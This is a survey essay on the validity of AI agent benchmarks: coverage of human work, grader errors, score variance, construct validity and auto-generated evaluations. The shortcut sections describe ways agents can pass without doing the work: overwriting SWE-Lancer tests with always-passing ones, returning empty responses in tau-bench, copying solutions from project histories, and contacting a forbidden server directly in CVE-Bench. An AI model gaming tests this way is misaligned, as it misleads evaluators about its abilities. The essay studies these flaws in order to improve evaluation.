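Even if convenience is the reason, the individual benchmarks may still be good. SWE-bench can measure how well an agent fixes software without including legal tasks. Problems arise when people use the whole collection to judge how well agents can do human work, or when developers use it to decide what to improve. Wang and colleagues worry mainly about how developers use it. They point out that benchmarks influence both what agents practise and how people evaluate them, and their project page, *AI Agents for Human Work*, warns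 that progress on a narrow set of tasks may not raise productivity more broadly.

How much this matters depends partly on whether skill at software work carries over to other fields. Wang and colleagues concede that it may, since people can use software for tasks in almost any field, but add that general programming tests miss much of what is specific to each field.

*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has 130 tasks in 35 occupations, and it ran most of its strongest models inside programs made for coding agents. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, scored 47.8 on administrative tasks and 46.1 on business and finance, compared with 39.2 on computing and mathematics. So an agent built for programming isn't necessarily worse at office work. But the tasks in different fields may not be equally hard, and these scores come from only 65 tasks in total. It would be better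 to test whether models' scores on software benchmarks predict their scores in another field, such as accounting. If they do, software tests can replace accounting tests when the only goal is to rank models.

Another difficulty is that a benchmark can represent the labour market in several ways. According to the DeepLearning.AI summary, office and administrative support has more workers than management (18.2 million to 11 million), but management ranks first by total pay ($1,326 billion a year to $870 billion). A designer who wants to match the labour market has to choose between these rankings, and the statistics don't determine which is right.

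GDPval selects tasks by their economic value. Li and colleagues object that such benchmarks frame AI as a replacement for people, so their benchmark, JobBench, tests work that people want to hand over. It draws on a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated from one to five how much they wanted AI to do each of their duties. Reporters gave one of their highest ratings to checking facts against reference material. One GDPval task gives the agent a packet of sources and asks for an edited article. In a JobBench task, the agent has to compare several years of water-quality data with official guidance, identify the communities at risk, and assemble the material for a story.

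The two approaches overlap more than this criticism suggests. Li and colleagues kept occupations with an average rating above three, but then ranked them by total wages. Workers' preferences also don't show which jobs employers will actually give to agents. *Who Delegates to AI?* offers evidence on that by examining the instructions that people on GitHub have written for agents. But most of them are technically sophisticated early adopters, so a benchmark that copied their choices would represent that group.

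For some purposes, the labour market is the wrong standard. A test of a dangerous or rare ability has to represent the situations in which that ability matters, and a sample of tasks in proportion to employment would contain hardly any of them. Very few people break into computer networks for a living, for example, but a government that wants to know whether an agent could do so needs many tasks of that kind. Similarly, the shop needs many test cases with refunds above $100, even though such refunds are rare.

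### Three principles for better benchmarks

Wang and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers improve coverage, realism and the level of detail in their results. For coverage, they say a new benchmark should either address a neglected field in which much of the work is digital, such as management or law, or include many fields. It should also test a more balanced set of skills. *GDPWorks*, a set of 83 tasks described in *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), broadens coverage by adding 36 occupations that are missing from GDPval, though the paper states that the set isn't weighted by GDP.

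Wang and colleagues found that 27.0% of the sampled tasks require only one skill and 32.6% require at least four. Tasks written by people, as in GDPval, often combine more fields and skills than tasks generated automatically. They therefore prefer tasks written by people, and advise designers who do generate tasks to start from combinations of skills that occur in real jobs. However, the number of skills is only a proxy for realism, since a real job may need just one skill and an artificial task can easily combine six.

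Wang and colleagues base their recommendation about detail on a second analysis, in which they divided records of agents' work into small steps and used the number of steps to measure a task's complexity. They define an agent's autonomy level as the highest complexity at which it still succeeds more often than a chosen threshold, such as 80%. In software, success rates fell sharply as complexity increased. The benchmarks had few tasks with more than six steps outside computing, business and office work, so they offer little evidence about long jobs in other fields. A single average hides both the drop in success and the shortage of long tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest deriving intermediate checkpoints from recordings of people doing the work, so that a designer can see how far an agent got.

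### Which part of the work the score checks

A benchmark can include the right kind of work and still check only part of it. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in individual tasks. Hua, Na and colleagues also start from O\*NET, but they consider an occupation too broad a label and a single task too narrow. For example, compiling a table from several reports could be the last step of an analysis or a check during an audit.

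The researchers kept 12,464 task statements from occupations that require at least a medium amount of preparation. Software sorted a subset of 8,372 into 108 clusters. After several rounds of suggestions from a language model, the researchers merged the clusters into 18 work activities, including analysis, inspection, teaching and record-keeping. Two reviewers later matched all 18 names to their definitions correctly, although the boundary between record-keeping and carrying out a procedure remained weak.

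Hua and colleagues want each benchmark to report the activity it represents, the conditions under which the agent works, what the work must leave behind for the next person or system, and which part of that the grader checks. For the shop, the activities are carrying out a procedure and record-keeping, and the work must leave behind a refund, an updated order and a reply. A grader that checks only the refund misses the order and the reply. They call an unchecked requirement an evaluation gap if the task or the benchmark's own claims include it. If only the wider workplace would impose the requirement, as with a signature from the accounts department, they call it a scope boundary, and the score is still valid for what the benchmark claims.

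They applied this scheme to one task from each of three benchmarks. The GDPval task is to build a tool that assesses the risk of giving an applicant a federal grant. Real grant offices would also need approvals and an audit trail, but GDPval isn't presented as a test of those, so their absence is a scope boundary. The task's public grading list also has a gap, because it doesn't check whether the tool works for all types of applicant, which the task requires. The experts who compare GDPval deliverables might notice this, but someone using only the list would not.

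OfficeQA Pro consists of questions about a collection of US Treasury bulletins. In the task that Hua and colleagues examined, the agent must compare defence spending in 1940 and 1953 after adjusting for inflation. The grader checks only the final number, so an agent could pass by remembering the answer, even though the benchmark is meant to test reasoning from the documents.

The third task comes from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark that includes tasks on connecting business services. The agent must write a program that uploads a list of users to a storage service. Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty versions: one uploaded five invented users, one uploaded only the first row, and one scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests. One added check, which compared the uploaded rows with the original list, rejected all three and still accepted the correct program.

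They then read the tests for all 25 public tasks of this type. The tests compared everything they should with the source data in 12 tasks, some of it in 10, and none of it in 3. So in 13 of the 25, an agent could alter data from the source and still pass. The problem was most common when the agent had to produce many records. In one task, a program could pass all 14 tests without opening the ticketing system whose records it was supposed to archive. Two researchers who judged the tasks independently agreed on 21 of the 25.

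The audit shows that wrong work could pass, but not that any tested agent submitted such work, so we can't use it to estimate how inflated the published scores are. It covers only one type of APEX-SWE task, and a single example from each of the other benchmarks is weak evidence about their remaining tasks. But the audit suggests that Wang and colleagues' coverage figures are too high. Their mapping uses a task's instructions, so the upload task can count towards record-keeping even though its tests never compare the records.

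### Requirements of the public sector

Government offices have requirements that private companies may not, such as political neutrality and strict procedural rules. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) derived six criteria for benchmarks from seven theories in public administration and related fields. The tasks should form a connected process, be realistic, and come from the public sector or have the same requirements. The results should include ordinary performance, cost and fairness between groups.

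Each task in a benchmark should be realistic, and the tasks together should cover every step of the real process. Studies of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and of MIDAS, an automated system in Michigan, attribute the failures to too much attention to the decision itself and too little to the steps before and after it. A benchmark would repeat this mistake if it gave an agent a complete case file and tested only its decision.

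Rystrøm and colleagues searched for papers on agent benchmarks and had a language model label about 1,300 of them. No benchmark met all six criteria. Only 20.7% reported cost and 1.9% reported fairness, and just one reported both. Eight were specific to the public sector and organised as a process. Their subjects included courts, climate finance and logistics.

The researchers read 54 of the papers themselves to check the model's labels. Their agreement with the model was good for cost and fairness but poor for connected processes, at 29.2% on a scale where 0% is the agreement expected by chance. The model was also more lenient on that criterion, accepting 27.3% of papers while people accepted 8.8%. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that this leniency strengthens their negative result, because a stricter reader would have found even fewer suitable benchmarks. That argument doesn't hold for relevance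 to the public sector, where the model labelled 15.2% of papers as relevant and people labelled 23.5%, so the model may have missed some.

The headline result also depends heavily on two of the criteria, cost and fairness. Only one benchmark reports both, so at most one can meet all six criteria, however good the tasks in the others are. Rystrøm and colleagues accept that general benchmarks can still be informative for governments, and they consider a benchmark better the more criteria it meets. A government office can run an existing benchmark and record the cost itself. Measuring fairness takes more work because the tasks have to vary by group, as in MAPS, which reports agents' performance in 11 languages.

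## When does a score show that the agent has the ability?

A benchmark with realistic tasks can still give misleading scores, because an agent may pass without having the ability being tested or fail for unrelated reasons. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) names two conditions that would prevent this. Task validity means an agent can solve a task exactly when it has the ability the designer wants to measure. Outcome validity means the grader passes an agent exactly when the agent has solved the task.

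Suppose the kitchenware shop's test database has a leftover column with the correct decision on each refund. The agent can copy the answer without reading the policy, so the test lacks task validity. If the grader only searches the agent's reply for the word "refunded", the test lacks outcome validity.

Zhu and colleagues developed these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with how they reported results. These counts don't distinguish small flaws from large ones, so the researchers also measured how some flaws affected scores. In WebArena, a test of web browsing, two grading flaws raised scores by 1.4 to 5.2%. In SWE-Lancer, a test of software work, an agent could score 100% without doing any of the tasks.

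### Passing without the ability

WebVoyager tests agents on live websites, and some developers have reported success rates of nearly 90% on it. Xue, Qi and colleagues suspected that many of its tasks required very little browsing. For *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), they built a simple agent that searches Google, opens one of the results and checks whether the answer is there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks without ever using a website's menus or forms.

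Xue and colleagues then made a new benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 websites. The simple agent solved 22% of a 100-task sample, including nearly half of the easy tasks but only 3% of the hard ones. The best of six full agents, OpenAI's Operator, solved 61% of the benchmark. But shortcuts don't explain the whole difference between 90% and 61%. The new tasks are also harder in other ways, people graded the results instead of a language model, and the researchers told the agents not to use Google.

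Whether a shortcut is a problem depends on what we want to conclude from the score. Someone who wants to know a museum's opening hours doesn't mind if the agent finds them through Google. So WebVoyager may be a reasonable test of finding information online, but it is a poor test of navigating websites.

An agent can sometimes pass by doing nothing. Some customers in τ-bench ask for things the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable plane ticket, so the correct result is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that only returns empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Only 6% of the retail tasks have this weakness. The two kinds of validity can be hard to separate here. Zhu and colleagues first present the example as a failure of task validity, but later list it under the checks for outcome validity.

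Other shortcuts involve gaining access to the tests or the answers. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password and substitute a test that always passes. Zhu and colleagues showed that this was possible, but did not show that any agent on the leaderboard had done it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro, another software benchmark, after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

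A model may also have seen the answers during training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a new parameter called "edit_only", which wasn't in the instructions. In its reasoning, the model recalled the software version that introduced it.

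### Tasks that an agent can't solve as written

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source software projects. The agent reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests from the project check the result. The tests fit the original programmer's solution but may reject other good ones. In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another, the tests check that three faults are fixed, but the description covers only one of them.

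OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and the company concluded that 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had serious flaws in the tests or description. The rate is probably lower among the remaining tasks, because OpenAI chose tasks that models often fail, and those are more likely to be flawed.

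OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and researchers found 200 broken tasks among 731, while a separate review by software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of them. This is possible because OpenAI's definition of "broken" includes tests that accept incomplete work as well as tests that reject good work. The first kind raises the score and the second lowers it, so nobody can correct the score by adding or subtracting 30 points.

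A task can also become impossible after its release. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks in OSWorld, which tests agents' use of ordinary computer programs. This lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

To catch impossible tasks, the checklist recommends writing a program that solves each task automatically. It also recommends investigating odd results from early trials. If agents keep failing an easy task, it may be impossible, and if they pass only the difficult ones, there may be a shortcut. While revising CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into web applications, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents consistently passed one type of attack. The agents had to make an application contact a forbidden server, but they could contact the server themselves and still pass. After the researchers blocked this shortcut,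 success rates fell by 10%.

### Errors by the grader

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) examined how often graders are wrong by having three experts judge agents' work on 496 tasks. The experts spent a total of 89 hours reading the full record of every attempt, including the tool calls and their results. They disagreed with the official verdict on 92 tasks (18.5%).

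| Benchmark | Method of grading | Tasks reviewed | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | Database comparison and checks of the agent's messages | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | Language model | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL v4 | Comparison of tool calls and final state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | Language model | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

In one τ²-Bench task, a customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and know the total cost of their other upcoming flights. Those cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. It failed because the grader checked for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another task, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred them to a person without arranging either return. The agent passed because the expected database state was also unchanged and the grading criteria didn't require a return.

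A grader's errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out in the average score. On τ²-Bench, the grader wrongly failed eight attempts and wrongly passed three, so 9.8% of its verdicts were wrong, but the official score was only five tasks, or about 4.5 percentage points, too low. A developer who uses the individual verdicts to find and fix an agent's mistakes would be misled more often than the error in the average score suggests.

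Vaghasiya and colleagues tested only one agent on each benchmark, so their audit doesn't show how correcting the graders would change the rankings. An agent that behaves differently might also trigger different grader errors. For example, one that always listed both the old and new totals would have passed the flight task.

The researchers propose a grader that uses fixed rules to check facts, such as whether a calendar event exists. A language model judges only what is hard to put into rules, such as the quality of a reply, and it can't overrule a failed check. On 70 tasks with six models, this grader agreed with the experts 95.5% of the time, and in all 19 of its errors it was too strict. This is promising, but the tasks differed from those in the four audited benchmarks and may have been easier to grade.

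### Treating one run as a stable result

Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran all 95 LiveMCPBench tasks 23 times with the same setup. The lowest score was 57.9% (55 tasks passed) and the highest was 76.8% (73 tasks passed). The mean was 69.4%, and the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the mean, was 5.4 percentage points.

They attribute this spread to random variation in both the agent and the grader. For every run, the grader has a language model write a new list of key points for the task, and then has a model judge the attempt against that list. The same work can therefore be judged against a strict list in one run and a lenient one in the next. This means the 18.9-point range doesn't measure drift in the tools. The experiment also can't show how much of the variation comes from the grader alone, since that would require grading the same recorded attempts many times.

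To see how large this variation is, suppose that each of the 95 tasks were an independent toss of a weighted coin with a 69.4% chance of success. The standard deviation of the score would then be:

√(0.694 × 0.306 ÷ 95) ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points

The real scores varied slightly more than this, so the score from a single run of LiveMCPBench is about as unreliable as the share of heads in 95 coin tosses.

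This makes it hard to compare two agents. If both agents' scores vary as much as those of the agent in the audit, the difference between their single-run scores has a standard deviation of about 5.4 × √2 ≈ 7.6 points. Two equally good agents would then differ by more than 7.6 points roughly a third of the time. Averaging five runs for each agent would reduce the standard deviation to about 3.4 points.

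### What designers report

Statistical checks of this kind are rare. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53.4% came with evidence that they measured what their designers intended.

Problems often begin with the definition of the ability. Of the benchmarks, 78.2% included a definition of what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested. In 61.2%, the ability was treated as a combination of several parts. An "agentic" ability, for example, might include understanding a request and producing output in the right format. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 40.7% used artificial tasks at least in part.

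Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the ability, exclude unrelated difficulties, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for models having seen the answers, use statistics, analyse errors, and explain why the test is valid. The advice about unrelated difficulties is especially useful for agents. Suppose the refund agent understands the policy but writes dates in a format the payment tool rejects. It will fail most of the refund tasks, and the owner may conclude that it has poor judgement. The designer can test date formats separately, or let the agent try again after an error. Someone who read the failed attempts would also find the problem, because they would see the right decision followed by a rejected tool call.

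The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out many recent agent benchmarks and those that companies published themselves. The experts also had to make some difficult judgements, and when two of them reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general finding that many designers don't check their tests.

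### What connects a score to an ability?

After a designer fixes the shortcuts, the impossible tasks and the grader, and runs the test many times, the score reliably measures something. It may still be unclear whether to call that something "reasoning" or "good judgement". Psychologists have faced the same problem with tests for people. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three of their answers and considers which suits language models.

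The psychologist Denny Borsboom defends a causal account of validity, in which a test of reasoning is valid only if reasoning really exists in the test-taker and differences in reasoning cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this demands too much, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute. Researchers who study models' inner workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as doing addition or representing the Golden Gate Bridge. A defender of the causal account could reply that we should then stop attributing abilities to models. Freiesleben considers this too restrictive, since talking about abilities helps people describe and predict what models do.

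In Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's inferential account, validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from a score. The shop's owner would need evidence for each conclusion, for example, that the agent can handle refunds below $100 without supervision. This account avoids the question of what exists inside the model. Freiesleben objects that it does little to clarify what an abstract ability like reasoning is. It also makes validity very broad, because validity then includes the ethical consequences of using a score.

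Freiesleben prefers the nomological account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. It defines an ability by its place in a network of relations to other abilities and to things we can observe. A test is valid if its scores have the relations that the network predicts.

To measure reasoning, Freiesleben starts with an established theory of human abilities, which divides reasoning into narrow tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The designer builds a benchmark for each task, checks that it agrees with other benchmarks of the same task, and takes a weighted average of the results as the reasoning score. The designer compares scores across many models. Models that reason well should also do well on tests of working memory, but their reasoning scores should be unrelated to those for emotional intelligence. If the results don't fit, the designer must change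 either the benchmarks or the expected relations between abilities. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their designers are only beginning to adopt rigorous methods of validation.

The shop's designer could do something similar with the 60 paired requests that test judgement about refunds. Agents that score well on them should also score well on a test about the shop's warranty rules. Friendlier replies should make little difference to the score. If a manager reviews the agents' real decisions, the agents with high scores should have made fewer mistakes.

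One objection is that a theory of human abilities may not fit language models. Freiesleben accepts that the network may have to change, but thinks starting from the human theory keeps words like "reasoning" close to their ordinary meaning. Correlations between benchmarks raise a more serious problem. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) points out that models may do well on many benchmarks just because they are large and were trained on a lot of data. Scores on two bad tests of reasoning could then correlate strongly.

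Freiesleben's method partly addresses this because it also requires some scores to be unrelated. If large models are better at everything, their reasoning and emotional intelligence scores will rise together and the check will fail. But the designer couldn't determine from the correlations alone whether the tests are bad or the two abilities really do go together in language models.

An owner who only wants to know how many of last month's requests the agent would have closed correctly doesn't need such a network. The network matters when someone uses the score to claim that the agent has a general ability.

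### Does the score predict results elsewhere?

Someone choosing an agent needs to know whether the one with the best score will also do best at work. Predictive validity is how well test scores predict results elsewhere. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) measures it as the correlation between agents' ranking on a benchmark and their ranking on tasks outside it. The paper argues that this correlation should replace the average score as the basis for choosing between agents.

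They propose three tests, which they haven't yet run. The mildest is to hold back a random part of the benchmark and see whether the agents rank in the same order on it as on the rest. A harder test is to rank agents on some types of equipment, such as chillers, and check whether the ranking holds on another type, such as hydraulic pumps. The hardest is to reword the tasks, rename the equipment or add irrelevant details. An agent that understands the task should do equally well on the original and altered versions.

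Their most striking evidence comes from a contest with 149 registered teams. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results. The teams improved agents that help maintain industrial equipment, and all of them had to use the same language model. The contest had a planning part, where teams could change how the agent planned its work, and an execution part, where they could change how it carried out a fixed plan. Teams saw their scores on 11 tasks during the contest, and the organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden tasks about unfamiliar equipment.

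In the execution part, the correlation between the public and hidden rankings was −0.13, where 1 means the order is identical, 0 means there is no relation, and −1 means the order is reversed. The team with the best public score fell from 72.73% to 45.45%, while two teams rose from 45.45% to 63.64%.

This result is much weaker evidence than the size of the contest suggests. The execution part had only 13 entries left to compare, with five different public scores. Each of the 11 tasks is worth about nine points, so the leading team fell by only three passes, from eight to five, and the other two rose by two, from five to seven. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.64 to 0.45 and calls the result "suggestive only". The analysis of the contest goes too far in concluding that the public scores carry no signal.

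The interval makes a strong positive correlation unlikely, but there are at least two possible reasons for this. The hidden tasks may have required different skills from the public ones, or the entries may have been so similar that 11 tasks were too few to rank them reliably. In the second case, even another set of tasks about the same equipment would have produced a different ranking. The organisers could have investigated this by running the entries on the public tasks several times. If the ranking changed from run to run, we couldn't expect it to predict anything else.

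The planning part had 20 entries and a correlation of 0.69, so a good public rank was a fairly good sign there. But the average score fell by 11.3 points on the hidden tasks. Luck may explain some of this drop, because the organisers chose each team's best public result, and luck usually helps make one attempt the best of many.

A grading mistake also affected who won. The organisers wanted 10% of the score to depend on how well the meaning of an answer matched the reference. However, that measure ran from 0 to 1 while the other parts ran from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect on the total. On the correct scale, the top two teams would have swapped places.

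### Would maintainers accept the code?

In open-source projects, a maintainer usually has to review a change before merging it into the project. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the research organisation METR, compares test results with maintainers' decisions about whether to merge. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

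Maintainers can disagree with one another or change their minds, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the merge rate was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score on average, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected code was badly written or ignored the project's standards, and some broke something else or didn't solve the original problem. The tests missed some real faults, as well as style problems that the benchmark was never meant to measure.

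METR and OpenAI can both be right, because tests can easily be too strict in some tasks and too lenient in others. OpenAI found that the tests in SWE-bench Verified often reject good solutions. When METR showed maintainers some changes that had failed the tests, it found wrongly rejected work in only one of 27 tasks. METR was checking the particular solutions that models wrote, whereas OpenAI looked at whether the tests could reject a correct solution. OpenAI also chose unusually troublesome tasks.

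The gap may be a different size for current agents, since the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model also had only one attempt, without the feedback a human contributor would normally get. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. METR also found some evidence that merge rates were improving more slowly than benchmark scores, but this evidence became much weaker when it included only the models that were the best at the time of their release.

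The shop's owner could use METR's method before trusting the refund test. A manager would review a mix of decisions by experienced staff and by the agent that passed the test, without knowing who made each one. If the manager objected to 20% of the agent's decisions, the owner could compare that with the rate for staff to see whether the problem was the agent or the manager's strictness.

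## Do automatically generated evaluations still need human judgement?

Writing and checking an evaluation takes a lot of expert time, and the result soon goes out of date as models improve. Several research groups have therefore handed most of the work to AI systems, which write the tasks, build the environment and produce the grader. These systems can already produce a complete benchmark without help, but it is less clear whether they can identify which benchmarks are worth having.

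### How an AI system writes an evaluation

*AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), from the biotechnology company Genentech and the Korean university KAIST, describes a system that writes tests for agents that analyse scientific data. People choose a field, such as materials science, and a coding agent does everything else.

The agent begins by proposing what to measure, in a plan that Kim and colleagues call a concept. A concept specifies a scientific domain, a type of data, and the operations that a solver (an agent that attempts the task) has to carry out. One concept concerns perovskites, a family of crystals. The solver has to compute two quantities from the sizes of the ions in a crystal, then use them to predict the crystal's structure.

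Next, the agent writes a recipe, a plan for one task that fits the concept. The recipe specifies where the data come from, what the question reveals, what the solver has to find in the files, and how to compute the right answer. For the perovskite task, the recipe puts the ion sizes in one file and the classification rules in another, and leaves out the formulas. Because the recipe is separate from the concept, the agent can replace a bad task and keep the concept.

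The agent then builds the task by creating the files, writing the question and running code to get the reference answer. Here the question asks for the structure of a compound of caesium, lead and bromine, and the answer is "distorted perovskite". The grader only has to check for an exact match.

After that, the same model attempts the task three times without seeing the answer. It then reads the attempts and judges whether the question and data lead to a single definite answer. If they do, the task counts as easy when all three attempts succeed, moderate when some do, and hard when none do.

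If a task is unclear or too easy, the agent rewrites the recipe, and after four unsuccessful rewrites in a row it changes the concept. It stops after at most ten rounds and writes notes on what worked, which it uses when proposing later concepts. In a materials science trial, solvers succeeded 35.0% of the time on tasks from a system with these notes and 66.7% on tasks from a system without them.

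Some of the revisions look like real improvements. In one biology task, the solver had to count molecules that each carried a short genetic barcode, which at first only required counting the different barcodes. The agent then added sequencing errors to the data, so a single original barcode could appear in several versions. All three attempts counted the versions as separate molecules and got the wrong answer. Real sequencing data contain such errors, so a biologist would want an agent to notice them.

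But revising a task until the model fails can make it less like ordinary work, which was also the main worry about APEX-Agents. The definition of "hard" doesn't distinguish a realistic sequencing error from a pointless complication.

The system also relies heavily on human judgement about what to measure. For each field, Kim and colleagues gave it 100 questions from a human-made benchmark, and it extracted a concept from each question. It also searched scientific papers for the steps researchers follow when they analyse data.

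### Are the generated tasks better or only harder?

Kim and colleagues ran the system once with Claude Opus 4.8 in every role and once with GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model wrote 50 tasks in each of three fields. Ten models then attempted the tasks, and the table compares their average accuracy on them with their accuracy on the human-made benchmarks.

| Field | Human-made tasks | Tasks by Opus 4.8 | Tasks by GPT-5.6 Sol |
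|---|---|---|---|
| Computational biology | 79.8% | 57.4% | 74.1% |
| Materials science | 95.7% | 70.2% | 77.6% |

The paper's headline result, that accuracy was 22.4 and 25.5 percentage points lower on the generated tasks than on human-made ones, applies only to the tasks by Opus 4.8. For those by GPT-5.6 Sol, the differences were 5.7 and 18.1 points. The comparison in biology is also rough, because the scores on the human-made tasks come from a public leaderboard, where some models ran with a different amount of reasoning. The third field, clinical imaging, has no comparable score on human-made tasks because its human-made benchmark uses a different grading method.

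Solvers can do badly on a task because it is demanding or because it is broken, so task quality matters. The generated tasks received higher average quality ratings than the human-made ones in all three fields. In biology, for example, the human-made tasks averaged 3.18 out of 5, those by Opus 4.8 averaged 3.93, and those by GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.28. However, the two models that wrote the generated tasks also did the rating.

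Both models preferred the tasks by GPT-5.6 Sol, so at least Opus 4.8 didn't rank its own tasks first. Both might still prefer the kind of task that models write. One of the three criteria was how much a task requires planning, tool use and several steps of interpretation, and the system is designed to generate tasks that require these. The human-made materials tasks scored 4.76 on verifiability, which means having a clear answer that someone can check, while the generated sets scored 3.49 and 3.93. The human-made tasks still had a lower overall average because the models rated them much less useful and less suitable for testing agents. Kim and colleagues' ratings include none from a materials scientist, who might disagree.

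Some solvers may also have failed because the questions were ambiguous. The biology tasks by Opus 4.8 were much harder than those by GPT-5.6 Sol and scored lower for verifiability (3.08, compared with 4.08). Ambiguity can't explain all the failures, since the newer model GPT-6 Astra answered 81.0% of the Opus tasks correctly. Unless it often made the same mistakes as the answer key, at most about a fifth of those tasks can be impossible.

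*AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026), a study from Amazon, gives a better idea of how much apparent difficulty comes from defects. Its system plans the solution before it writes the task. In one example, a purchasing manager asks whether the company's Asian suppliers are "hitting the mark" this quarter. The plan specifies which records the agent needs, where the required standard of 90% on-time delivery appears, and which misleading records to put nearby, such as an 85% standard for something else. The system then creates the data, computes the true rate (81.25%) from them, and writes the grader.

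Even with this planning, many tasks were faulty. At higher difficulty settings, the system produced 350 candidate office tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted each one eight times, and 57% were hard, meaning that its average score on the task was below 0.30. After three rounds of repairs, Noronha and colleagues kept 280 tasks, of which 39% were hard, so the number of hard tasks fell from about 200 to about 109. Some repairs may have accidentally made a sound task easier, but much of the original difficulty probably came from missing data, wrong answers and bad graders.

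Human inspectors then checked that every remaining task had a reachable answer, that the misleading records didn't block every route to it, and that the grader matched the request. The finished set is therefore evidence for automatic generation followed by human inspection, but we don't know how good it would have been without the inspectors.

One advantage of generated benchmarks is that designers can replace them quickly. Opus 4.8 averaged 62.3% on the tasks that it wrote itself, and Claude Opus 5 averaged 81.8% on the same tasks, so the test lost much of its difficulty within one generation of models. Writing a new task cost between $22 and $58 with Opus 4.8 and about $110 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

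### Meta's experiment with human direction

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) at Meta's research laboratory FAIR directly tested what people add to automatically generated evaluations. Their framework, AutoBenchmark, has an agent create a benchmark for AI research agents. The agent in the experiment used the model Muse Spark 1.1.

The agent worked under four levels of human direction. At the lowest, it had only some general rules and chose the subject, the ability and the method itself. At the second, a person told it in one sentence what the benchmark should test. At the third, a person wrote a full specification and selected source material for the agent. At the highest, the person also read the results partway through and told the agent what to change.

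People chose the subjects of three benchmarks. Graveyard Bench tests whether an agent avoids proposing research ideas that have already failed, and draws on examples such as medical practices that later trials overturned. SilentTrain Bench gives the agent a program for training an AI model. The program runs without an error message but contains a fault that makes the trained model worse, and the agent has to fix that fault. Rebuttal Bench uses public reviews of scientific papers and has the agent judge whether the authors' reply resolves a reviewer's criticism.

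Each benchmark had ten tasks, and the agent had ten iterations to improve them. Before any solver started, the agent had to supply a reference solution that scored at least 0.9 with its own grader. Muse Spark and a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, then attempted each task once, with up to 24 hours per task. The agent could read their attempts and scores before revising the benchmark.

An agent rewarded for low scores could write impossible tasks. To prevent this, Muse Spark also reviewed each version of the benchmark for construct validity, correctness, feasibility and usefulness, and gave an overall verdict. The agent could build only on versions that passed all five criteria, and it continued from the one on which Muse Spark scored lowest.

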